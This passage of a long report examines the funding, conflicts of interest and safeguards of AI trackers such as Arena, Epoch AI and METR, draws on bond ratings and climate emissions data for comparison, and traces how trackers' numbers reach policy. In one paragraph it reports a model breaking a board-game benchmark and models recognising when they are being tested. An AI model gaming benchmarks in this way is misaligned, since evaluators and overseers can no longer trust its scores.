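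| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | None | Uses models free of charge |

Arena has changed the most. It raised $100 million in its first round in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In its funding announcement, Arena said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role.

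Arena's customers include some of the companies it ranks, and Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among them. Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, grew from $30 million at the time of the January funding round to $100 million in June. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, so a large developer unhappy with its ranking could cut its spending quickly. The paid service helps developers improve their models using feedback from the same community that votes on the ranking. Arena therefore makes money when companies try to please its voters, and their doing so makes the ranking less informative.

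Epoch AI relies heavily on one philanthropic funder for its donations. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has given about $47.8 million, or 96% of the listed donations with stated amounts. Nearly half of that money came in one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income can't be calculated from the list, because Epoch AI doesn't publish what its clients pay and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

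Those clients include two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, as well as AI developers. Epoch AI also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that these shares would gain most in the scenarios where its work mattered most, giving it more money when it needed it. But the holdings give it a small financial interest in the success of an industry whose growth it measures, and its estimates of chip sales could influence investors. Epoch AI does not say how large the holdings are. Anthropic has announced a rule that evaluators hold no equity in the companies they assess, but such a rule would be harder to apply to a tracker that covers the whole industry.

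METR takes no money from AI companies. It names many donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but doesn't say how much each gave. It also bans donations from employees of frontier developers, including gifts they direct someone else to make, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Having several large donors makes METR less vulnerable than Epoch AI to one funder's change of mind, but without the amounts, outsiders can't tell how evenly the donors share the cost.

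METR's main material benefit from the industry is free use of models, which it relies on for engineering and research as well as evaluations. A developer could end this access at any time, and METR would then have to pay market prices or run fewer tests. METR's confidentiality policy, outlined in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), also limits disclosure of some information about funding and relationships with laboratories.

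### What happened when bond issuers paid

Bond ratings provide unusually good evidence on whether it matters who pays. A rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and can charge either the investors who use the grade or the borrower who receives it. Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging borrowers in 1974, when its rival Moody's already charged borrowers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change.

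While Standard & Poor's charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it switched to charging bond issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. It raised ratings only for bonds that would bring higher fees or came from weaker borrowers, where its conflict of interest was greater. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out other explanations, such as a change in the economy, which should have affected both agencies' ratings.

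Arena is the AI tracker most like a rating agency, because it ranks its own customers. It has less control over individual scores than a rating agency, since the public casts the votes, but it sets the rules, such as how many private variants to allow, how often to show each model and which results to publish. Payment can't explain the practices that Singh and colleagues found, which predate the launch of Arena's commercial service in September 2025. Arena already had a reason to accommodate large developers, because a ranking without their newest models would have attracted fewer users. The evidence from bond ratings suggests that payment has since strengthened that pressure.

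The comparison fits Epoch AI less well. A developer that commissions a benchmark isn't buying a rating, and the companies covered by most of Epoch AI's estimates of chips and data centres don't pay for them. The comparison is most relevant to paid evaluations of particular models, which Epoch AI has done for Google DeepMind and xAI. Apollo Research bases its case for paying evaluators on larger, better-established industries. Bond rating is one of them, and its history suggests that someone other than the company being judged should pay the evaluator, or at least that the payment should not depend on the result.

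### Industry money and safety money

Some people worry that funding from AI companies will make trackers' findings less alarming, while others worry that funding from philanthropists concerned about AI's dangers will make the findings more alarming.

Epoch AI responds to the first concern by saying that it insists on editorial control over anything it publishes and charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. It also argues that working with important decision-makers shows it which questions matter. Interested parties can produce useful data if outsiders can check it, as an oil company did for decades with world energy statistics. But FrontierMath shows that a contract can limit what a tracker tells the public without changing its analysis.

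A philanthropic funder could shape which questions a tracker asks. Coefficient Giving has long supported work on AI risk, and a tracker that needs its next grant might prefer topics that make AI look fast-moving and dangerous. About 93% of its money for Epoch AI came as general support, which lets the staff choose their projects. The rest was for named purposes, mainly the public data-centre tracker. General support makes it harder for a funder to directly control a particular finding, but the prospect of renewal can still influence the staff.

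Epoch AI describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, says its staff disagree about it, and does not recommend policies. The organisations that former employees have started provide some evidence of this disagreement. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Besiroglu, also a co-founder, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, which creates data to help AI automate work.

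METR is more open about its starting point. Its mission is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, so its questions reflect a concern about danger. But it has also published results that weaken the case for rapid progress, including a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A researcher who owns Google shares can step aside from an evaluation of Gemini, but one who believes that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, or that such fears are absurd, would hold that belief during any evaluation.

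Funding from AI companies and funding from donors worried about AI also don't necessarily balance each other. A company seeking investment and a worried donor may both welcome a steep graph of progress, for opposite reasons. A tracker funded by both could overestimate the speed of progress without displeasing either. Overestimates therefore need particularly careful checking by people who share neither interest.

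Influence from companies is better documented than influence from safety-minded donors. The FrontierMath and Arena cases include specific contracts, scores and dates, but there is no comparable evidence of a donor changing a tracker's result. That lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because donors would mostly influence which studies get started, and studies that never began leave no evidence.

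### Access and future jobs

A tracker that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on their goodwill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and how closely, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish good-faith testing.

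For its Frontier Risk Report, METR could see internal models but had to let companies withdraw silently or redact their own information. As one reader commented, METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need to be evaluated. METR has been unusually frank about how this affected the report. It acknowledged setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and trying not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they could make all four companies look slightly better than they would in a report by someone who never needed to work with them again.

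Staff who move between organisations create a similar problem, because an employee who hopes to work for a developer, or to sell to one, has a reason to avoid offending it. The departures from Epoch AI to Mechanize do not show that any Epoch AI estimate was biased, and banning such moves would make it even harder to recruit people who understand frontier training. A sensible policy would require staff to tell their employer when they start discussing a job with a company, and to stop working on that company's results. Epoch AI says that it may negotiate a fair price when former staff want to make money from work they did there. This protects its assets but doesn't deal with conflicts of interest that arise before someone leaves.

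Staff also move between monitoring organisations. Jean-Stanislas Denain helped develop Epoch AI's method for combining benchmarks and now works at METR. METR has also paid Epoch AI to build a software engineering benchmark. This spreads expertise, but organisations that share staff and projects may also share assumptions.

### Which safeguards work

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and its timing matters. A reader who knew in November 2024 that OpenAI owned FrontierMath could have treated o3's score with caution in December. The acknowledgement came on the day o3 was announced, which was too late for the mathematicians, who had already done the work. Useful disclosure would also include amounts. Epoch AI tells readers that xAI paid for model evaluations, but not how much.

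Editorial control stops a company from rewriting a tracker's conclusions, but it does little to prevent self-censorship, where the tracker leaves out a claim without being asked. Some of the remaining pressure comes from payment or access that depends on the result. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that evaluators should be able to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company can't get a passing result by withholding information.

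Hidden test sets make memorisation harder, but only if they are hidden from every developer, and secrecy makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI has instead tried using 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned a solution. For later models, Epoch AI can exclude any problem that someone solved before the model's training data ends. This method needs no secrecy and gives no company privileged access, but it works only in subjects where people can recognise a correct answer that they couldn't find themselves.

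Safeguards against companies will not stop a model from finding a loophole on its own. Stewart reports in Epoch AI's October newsletter that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch's board-game benchmarks. Arena says that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model recognises that it is taking a test. Trackers therefore have to review what models did during a test as well as count the correct answers.

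Letting every developer test 27 variants on Arena would make the rankings fairer, but all the published scores would still be too high. A limit on the number of variants would reduce this inflation, and publishing every score would let readers correct for it. The companies that test the most variants have the most to lose from both rules, and some of them are Arena's customers.

Having several trackers helps most when they differ in their data, methods and funding. Stanford's AI Index, for example, can't catch an error in the figures it takes from Epoch AI. Singh and colleagues were in a better position to check Arena because they combined public data with their own measurements, although most of them worked for Cohere, which had a commercial reason to look for faults in a ranking that included its own models. LMArena found mistakes in their work, and other researchers could weigh the claims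 because both sides had published figures. In October 2026, Epoch AI began auditing other organisations' benchmarks in a project called Benchmark Reviews. It also produces benchmarks of its own, which someone else needs to audit.

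## What did open energy and emissions data change in climate policy?

Climate researchers have dealt with secretive companies, disputed estimates and funders with a stake in the results for much longer than AI trackers have, and there is now a record of how people used their data. A dataset's influence is easiest to trace when someone uses a figure from it in a law, a court claim or an order to inspect a factory, and much harder when the data only circulate while governments act for other reasons.

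### A banned gas that kept appearing

Factories once used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production under the treaty, and from 2006 the reported total was close to zero.

CFC-11 has no natural source and survives in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average. Scientists can therefore calculate the world's emissions without asking any producer:

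emissions = change in the atmospheric stock + amount broken down

The atmosphere holds roughly 5.2 million tonnes of the gas, and about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 35,000, emissions must have been 65,000.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), a team led from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that rise. Old foam and refrigerators leak the gas, but those leaks should shrink with time, so the most likely explanation was new, unreported production.

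*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) then traced part of the increase to its source. The researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, where concentrations spike when the wind blows from a polluting region, and traced the air back with weather models. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40–60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest because large parts of the world have no station near enough.

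By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had asked Chinese foam makers what they used. It reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. In a 2021 follow-up paper, Montzka and colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Another team found that eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level.

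No other climate or ozone dataset has such a clear record of changing what polluters did. Emissions fell soon after the publicity, too abruptly to be explained by a slowing leak from old foam, and largely in the region the scientists had identified. But other conditions helped a lot. A treaty already banned production, foam makers could buy substitutes, and the Chinese government had agreed to enforce the ban and had the power to do so.

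### Sources and sinks that must add up

The same arithmetic is harder for carbon dioxide, because forests, soils and oceans exchange huge amounts of it with the air. The Global Carbon Project, an academic network, publishes this carbon budget every year. It is not a government body, but much of its work depends on public research money and official energy statistics. The University of Exeter leads the budget, and more than 90 other institutions took part in the latest edition, according to the project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

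Carbon that people release has to end up in the atmosphere, the ocean or the land. The figures for 2025 in Friedlingstein and colleagues' *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC), are:

| Where the carbon came from or went | GtC in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels and cement | 10.5 ± 0.5 |
| Land-use change, such as deforestation | 1.2 ± 0.7 |
| **Total released** | **11.7** |
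| Added to the atmosphere | 4.4 ± 0.2 |
| Absorbed by the ocean | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Absorbed by the land | 3.6 ± 0.9 |
| **Total accounted for** | **11.2** |
| **Imbalance** | **0.5** |

The team estimates each part of the carbon budget separately. Fossil emissions come from energy and cement statistics, the atmospheric increase from measuring stations, and the land sink from models of vegetation. In editions before 2017, the team calculated the land sink as the remainder, which made the budget balance automatically and hid any error.

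An imbalance of 4% looks impressively small, but it is partly luck. If the five errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is:

√(0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.4 GtC

India's fossil emissions are about 0.9 GtC a year. If a country with emissions that large left them out of the official statistics, one year's carbon budget would not reliably reveal it. A persistent error is more likely to show up in the long-run average. The latest edition of the budget has an average gap of 0.6 GtC a year since 1959, whereas *Global carbon budget 2025* reported one close to zero. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that a new estimate of how much CO2 cement reabsorbs raised the historical record of fossil emissions by 0.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. That is only about 0.08 GtC, so most of the change in the gap must have other causes.

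Researchers also use mismatches like this to find out which of their methods is wrong. *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget* addressed some long-standing mismatches and concluded that the natural land sink was substantially smaller than earlier estimates and emissions from land-use change were higher.

The figure politicians quote most is the remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO2 people can still emit before warming reaches 1.5°C. It now stands at 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions at the 2026 rate. Such a budget has had at least one traceable legal effect. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court considered a national budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onward, which a government-appointed advisory council had derived from the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Emissions allowed under the country's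 2030 target would have used up nearly all of it. The court treated the budget as uncertain but used it in ruling that the climate law left too much of the burden to later years. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%.

### From production records to a $75 billion bill

Carbon Majors assigns emissions to the companies and states that produced the fuel, rather than to the countries or people that burned it. Richard Heede, an independent researcher who co-founded the Climate Accountability Institute, began the project in 2005. The original list included producers whose fuel or cement accounted for at least 8 million tonnes of carbon a year, a cut-off meant to keep the list manageable (Heede 2013, *Supplementary materials*).

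The calculation starts from production that the companies themselves reported:

emissions ≈ fuel sold × share burned × carbon content + emissions from producing it

The "share burned" excludes oil used in products such as plastics and asphalt. Using this method, *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions* (Heede, 2013) attributed 914 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases to 90 producers, with records going back to 1854. That was 63% of the world's industrial CO2 and methane emissions since 1751. Investor-owned companies accounted for 315 billion tonnes, or about 22% of the world total. The rest was traced to state-owned companies and to nation-states such as the former Soviet Union, which are much harder to sue.

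Heede said he wanted to establish the history and invite people to consider its relevance to public policy, and lawyers soon did. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose town lies below a growing glacial lake, sued the German power company RWE. Heede had estimated RWE's share of historical industrial emissions at 0.47%, so Luciano Lliuya asked the company to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000. A German appeal court dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the risk to his house was too low, but accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage abroad.

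In 2024 Vermont and New York used the same idea in "climate superfund" acts, which charge fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. Vermont's *An act relating to climate change cost recovery* defines a responsible party as an extractor or refiner to which the state attributes at least a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2024. An oil producer would reach that total by pumping roughly 230,000 barrels a day for those 30 years, if each barrel adds about 0.4 tonnes of CO2.

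The link to Carbon Majors is well documented. Iarrapino (2024), testifying for the environmental group Conservation Law Foundation, told Vermont's legislators that the companies could not dispute the underlying figures because the companies had published them themselves. After the law passed, the state agency responsible for it asked for advice on identifying companies and calculating their shares, which Heede (2024) provided in *Response to Request for Information*. In New York, the sponsor's memo cited a March 2024 update of Heede's work to rank companies and gave sample payments, including $644 million for Saudi Aramco and $222 million for ExxonMobil (Green Energy Times, 2025). If those are yearly sums, Aramco would have paid about a fifth of the total.

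New York sought to collect $75 billion from companies over 25 years, starting in 2028, under its climate superfund law. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the state could not enforce the law because the Clean Air Act and the federal government's control of foreign policy override it (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Tests State Laws*). The judge sided with 22 Republican state attorneys general and business groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New York cannot enforce law demanding companies pay climate change superfund*. A second federal judge reached the same conclusion on 23 September and permanently barred enforcement (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*).

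Neither decision depended on whether Heede's numbers were right. Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* reports that a pending Supreme Court case on climate lawsuits could make the first ruling much less important. The federal government has also sued to stop Vermont's act, according to the Justice Department's statement on the August ruling.

The oil industry's main scientific objection is to how a company's emissions are linked to specific damage. Scientific American reported that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, told Vermont that the state had to do more than assert that a company's emissions caused the state's costs. Heede replied that companies' own records fully document their contributions. Both can be right, because production records are good evidence of how much carbon a company sold, but working out how much that carbon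 contributed to a particular flood takes climate models and a judgement about how to divide responsibility between the company that sold the fuel and the people who burned it.

Heede's role also raises a question about independence. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group critical of the laws, points out that a 2024 press release for a federal superfund bill quoted Heede praising the bill. Opponents can attack a dataset more easily when the person who built it also campaigns for its use. Here the harm to the data's credibility is limited, because other people can repeat the calculation from the same production records.

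### Coal plants and national promises

The Global Coal Plant Tracker, run by the US nonprofit Global Energy Monitor, lists every known coal-fired generating unit of 30 megawatts or more and gives each one a status, from "announced" through "permitted" and "under construction" to "operating" and "retired". Researchers compile the entries from permits, company reports, news and satellite images, and publish the sources for each plant. The International Energy Agency (IEA), the OECD and the World Bank, all intergovernmental bodies, have used the data.

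The tracker's status column is useful to campaigners because a plant is much easier to stop before it is built. In 2021 the think tank E3G used the tracker in *No New Coal by 2021* to show that governments and companies had cancelled 76% of the coal capacity planned at the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement. The report also identified the few countries with most of the remaining plans, which gave diplomats a short list to work on. That September China promised to stop building coal plants abroad. The tracker helped campaigners choose their targets, but coal was also losing to cheaper power and banks were already becoming less willing to finance it, so nobody can say how many of the cancellations the tracker caused.

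Open data had less effect inside China. In September 2018 the tracker's report *Tsunami Warning* found, partly from satellite images, that 259 gigawatts of new coal capacity were under development there, roughly the size of the whole American coal fleet, despite the central government's attempts to restrain the provinces. Newspapers around the world covered the report. Yet developers in China began building more than 90 gigawatts of coal plants in 2024, the most in about a decade, because local governments and power companies wanted them.

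Energy monitoring has recently extended to the AI industry. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) cites another Global Energy Monitor tracker for the 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants that developers are adding to the American grid. It estimates that Anthropic's contracted sites will emit 17 to 38 million tonnes of CO2 in 2028, with a central figure of 32 million. At the project's estimate of about 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the central figure implies an average power use of 7.6 gigawatts. The emissions estimate depends heavily on the assumption that fossil-fuel plants will meet nearly all of the extra demand.

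Climate Action Tracker rates governments by estimating how their policies and pledges would affect their countries' emissions. The two research organisations behind it, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, compare these estimates with modelled emissions pathways that would limit warming to 1.5°C and with a range of views on each country's fair share. Ratings run from "1.5°C compatible" down to "critically insufficient". The projections rest on published data and models, but a fair share also depends on an ethical choice, such as how much weight to give past emissions.

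During the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, the tracker calculated that pledges for 2030 would lead to 2.4°C of warming. This cast doubt on a more optimistic figure of 1.8°C, which assumed that governments would keep their long-term promises. The summit asked countries to strengthen their 2030 targets within a year, but few large emitters did. The tracker's estimate was still 2.4°C at the end of 2022 and had risen to 2.6°C by 2024. Journalists and negotiators used the tracker's ratings, but the pledges that the ratings were meant to improve changed little.

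### Bad estimates, closed data and an oil company's spreadsheet

Open emissions data can be wrong. Climate TRACE, a nonprofit coalition, uses satellite images and machine learning to estimate the emissions of individual power plants, factories and other sites worldwide. *Assessment of the Climate TRACE global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney et al., 2024) compared its figures for American power plants with the researchers' own estimates, which draw on measurements from the plants. The two agreed well for the small minority of plants that Climate TRACE had analysed individually. For the others, they differed by about 50% on average, largely because Climate TRACE had assumed typical operating rates.

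Errors in estimates for individual plants can cancel out in the total and stay hidden. Suppose two identical plants run at 80% and 30% of capacity, and an analyst assigns the average, 55%, to both. The combined total is right, but the estimate is 31% too low for the first plant and 83% too high for the second. Such data may be accurate enough to track a country's emissions but not to justify fining a company.

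The IEA had the opposite problem with solar power. Its data on the past was excellent, but its main scenarios for the future were too low year after year. Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) reviewed the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* and noted that the 2010 edition expected the world to have 180 gigawatts of solar panels by 2024, a level it reached in January 2015. Later editions kept raising the starting point but assumed that yearly installations would stay roughly flat, while actual installations kept growing. The IEA defends its scenarios by saying that they show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. Many people read them as forecasts anyway, and a planner who did so would have built too much of other kinds of power generation. The errors did little harm to the agency's standing with governments.

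The IEA also charges for its most detailed data, although its member governments fund it. In 2021 Our World in Data, whose chart of training compute has the large gaps that Ritchie described, began a campaign asking those governments to replace the income from sales so that the data could be free to use. Researchers who bought a licence could not republish the data behind their own charts, which made their work hard to check. The agency has since made more of its data free, but in 2024 it was still selling the detailed energy balances. By contrast, the Global Carbon Project releases its figures and data under an open licence because it intends people to use them (Andrew, 2026, *Figures from the Global Carbon Budget 2026*).

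For decades, one of the best free alternatives to the IEA's data was the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which the oil company BP published every year from 1952 until 2023, when it handed the work to the Energy Institute, a professional body. Academics, journalists and governments used the spreadsheet, and the Global Carbon Project has drawn on it for recent years that official statistics do not yet cover. BP had an obvious conflict of interest, but this did less damage than one might expect because most of the numbers described past production and consumption, which anyone could compare with national statistics. The figures for oil reserves were the weakest, because BP largely repeated what governments claimed, including sudden and poorly explained increases by several OPEC countries in the 1980s. BP's ownership was less of a problem there than the lack of other data to check the claims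 against.

### What happens when a government stops asking

Independent estimates often rest on figures that companies must report by law. In the United States, the main source is the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 8,200 large emitters report to it each year, and the EPA used the data to compile the world's most complete national inventory, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). Outside groups also use the data. EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) analyses the reports to show which emitters are responsible.

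In September 2025 the EPA proposed to stop requiring reports from 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emitter, arguing that reporting had no material effect on the agency's core mission. The remaining category is oil and gas, and the EPA's list of rule changes shows that most of that industry would not have to report again until 2034. If the agency adopts the plan, the national record will almost stop after 2024. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from March to 30 October 2026 while the agency worked on its decision. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for that delay, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*.

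The final decision was still pending in August 2026, when Santarsiero (2026) described the overhaul as expected in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*. Some states have expanded their own reporting rules in the meantime, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. These rules can replace some of the federal data, but not for emitters in states without them. The EPA had already ended every requirement for carmakers to measure or report greenhouse gases from new road vehicles in February 2026.

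Many oil and gas companies publicly asked the EPA to keep the programme. But Santarsiero found from documents released under freedom-of-information law that the industry was privately pressing the agency to weaken a revised rule on reporting methane. One consultant had predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times under the new method, and another warned of an increase of about 16%. Reported emissions would rise even without new leaks, because the revised method would count methane that the old one had missed. An analyst at a trade-group meeting called the rule a "major PR headache". Companies seem willing to accept public data as long as they have some say in how emissions are calculated.

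Scientific monitoring also depends on governments. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) combines more than 40 global datasets to track warming and its causes, and finds that people had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025. It warns that geopolitical and public funding decisions threaten some of the measurements, including satellite and ocean measurements of how fast the Earth is gaining heat. An independent academic team can publish an annual update like this for a modest sum, but it could not afford to replace the satellites.

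### Did the data lead to action?

Open energy and emissions data mostly accompanied changes in climate policy rather than causing them. Growth in total CO2 emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% in the most recent one. Global Carbon Project researchers attribute much of the slowdown to solar power, wind power and electric vehicles, which now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, largely because the war with Iran raised oil prices and closed a shipping route, but total emissions should still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Cheaper solar panels and the closed shipping route changed emissions more than any dataset did, although subsidies and targets that relied on emissions data helped make the panels cheap.

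Some climate policies, however, could not exist without measurement. The European Union's carbon market requires each power plant and factory to hand over an allowance for every tonne it emits, which could not work if nobody could verify the emissions. But the law requires companies to report those figures, and governments enforce it. Independent trackers rarely supply the data for such policies. They matter most when they catch what official figures leave out, as with CFC-11, or when they put existing figures into a form that someone can act on. Heede, for example, added up production records that companies had already published and gave legislators a list of companies with each one's share of emissions.

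Open data had the clearest effects where someone already had the power to act on it. Chinese inspectors could close a factory, and a German court could order parliament to rewrite a law. New York had an emissions figure for each company and a law under which to use it, but two judges found that the state lacked the authority. Climate Action Tracker can rate a government's pledge inadequate, but no one can make that government improve it.

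### How far the comparison with AI holds

A tonne of CO2 is the same thing in every country and every year. Totals that include other greenhouse gases depend on a choice of time period, because methane traps more heat than CO2 but disappears sooner. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of CO2 over a century or about 80 over 20 years, and researchers can apply whichever figure they choose to the whole record. No invention makes a tonne of CO2 warm the planet more, so a limit expressed in tonnes keeps its meaning for decades. A FLOP is also a fixed unit, but better training methods change how much capability developers get from each FLOP, so a limit expressed in FLOP starts to lose its meaning as soon as those methods improve. Capability scores avoid that problem, but their builders have to keep replacing the tests.

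Climate scientists can measure a total in the atmosphere that no polluter controls. AI's nearest equivalent is comparing the chips that manufacturers have sold with those that outsiders have located. The gap is much larger, since Epoch AI can locate only about 46% of the computing power, while the carbon budget for 2025 closed to within 4%. The chip total is also less independent because it comes from the sellers' own accounts, although auditors check those and shareholders can sue over false ones. And because it covers only hardware, it can't reveal a secret advance in training methods, which leaves no trace in any stock that outsiders can measure, whereas illegal CFC-11 left one in the air over Korea.

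Even for CFC-11, the global balance showed only that someone was cheating, and regional stations were needed to show where. AI trackers have some data of both kinds, with sales data for estimating total compute and satellite images for examining individual sites. But a station downwind of Shandong detects emissions from every factory there, whereas a satellite image is useful only if it captures the right building.

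Climate policy's biggest advantage over AI monitoring is reporting required by law, even with the American programme in doubt. Industrialised countries send the United Nations an inventory of their emissions every year and publish it. Many large polluters also have to report emissions for each site, which lets outsiders test their methods against known figures. Gurney and colleagues could show that Climate TRACE was wrong about particular American power plants because those plants have to measure their chimney emissions. AI trackers have very few known figures to test against, because developers who are legally required to state their training compute mostly report it to officials rather than the public. If regulators published even old totals, perhaps two years after a model's release, outsiders could check how accurate their estimates had been.

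A measurement also has more force when people have agreed what it should be. The Montreal Protocol set the permitted amount of new CFC-11 at essentially zero, so any unexplained production was a violation. The Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal but doesn't say how much each country may emit, which is one reason Climate Action Tracker has to rely on contested ideas of fairness. AI has no agreed limit on compute or capability. If a tracker finds a model above 10^26 FLOP, its developer may have a reporting duty, but the finding doesn't show that anyone has done something wrong.

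Speed may be the hardest difference between climate and AI monitoring to overcome. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2012. Scientists published the rise in 2018 and located much of it in 2019, and emissions fell that same year. Even this success took about seven years. If the largest training runs kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate of five times a year, they would use about 78,000 times as much compute seven years later. Most climate data stays useful even when it is published slowly. Total CO2 emissions changed by about 1% between 2025 and 2026, so last year's figure is still a good guide to this year's, but a year-old figure for the largest training run could be five times too low.

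A data centre takes a year or more to build, and outsiders can spot it long before the chips arrive. AI trackers are in a similar position to people who track coal plants, who learned that it is most useful to count a plant while it is still a permit application. Listing planned data centres gives officials time to react, which they may not have if a tracker waits for a finished model to score well on a test, because the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

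## Have the trackers' numbers changed policy or company decisions?

Officials and executives may cite a tracker's number, use it as a reason for a decision, or decide differently because of it. Citations are easy to find, and a published explanation of a decision can show that the number was one of the reasons. Showing that the number changed the decision is much harder, because nobody can observe what people would have done without it.

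| What the tracker produced | Where it went | Strongest effect on record |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's compute estimates | Debate over legal thresholds | Cited to show which models a rule covers |
| Epoch AI's and METR's trends | International AI Safety Report | Cited |
| METR's time-horizon graph | Investors, companies and the press | Cited very widely |
| METR's account of an AI break-in | US Senate hearing | Used as evidence for new laws |
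| Epoch AI's method for combining benchmarks | Anthropic's risk assessments | Used, with Anthropic's own data |
| METR's proposal for company safety policies | Developers' policies, then state law | Probably changed what companies did |

### Where the compute thresholds came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rule. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

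Some secondary accounts credit Epoch AI's data with setting these thresholds. The three legal texts don't support that claim, because none of them names a tracker or shows how its drafters arrived at the number. The drafters may well have consulted Epoch AI's database, but that wouldn't mean they derived the thresholds from it.

Compute estimates clearly helped people see which models a threshold would cover. In December 2023 the European Commission said that 10^25 FLOP would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so the Commission must have relied on an outside estimate or on private information. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 puts GPT-4 just above the European threshold and well below the American one. Whether a law should cover such models or only their successors is a political choice that the estimate can't determine.

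Epoch AI describes its own role as similarly modest. It might publish an estimate of how many developers a threshold would affect and point out that lawmakers will have to raise the threshold to keep that number small.

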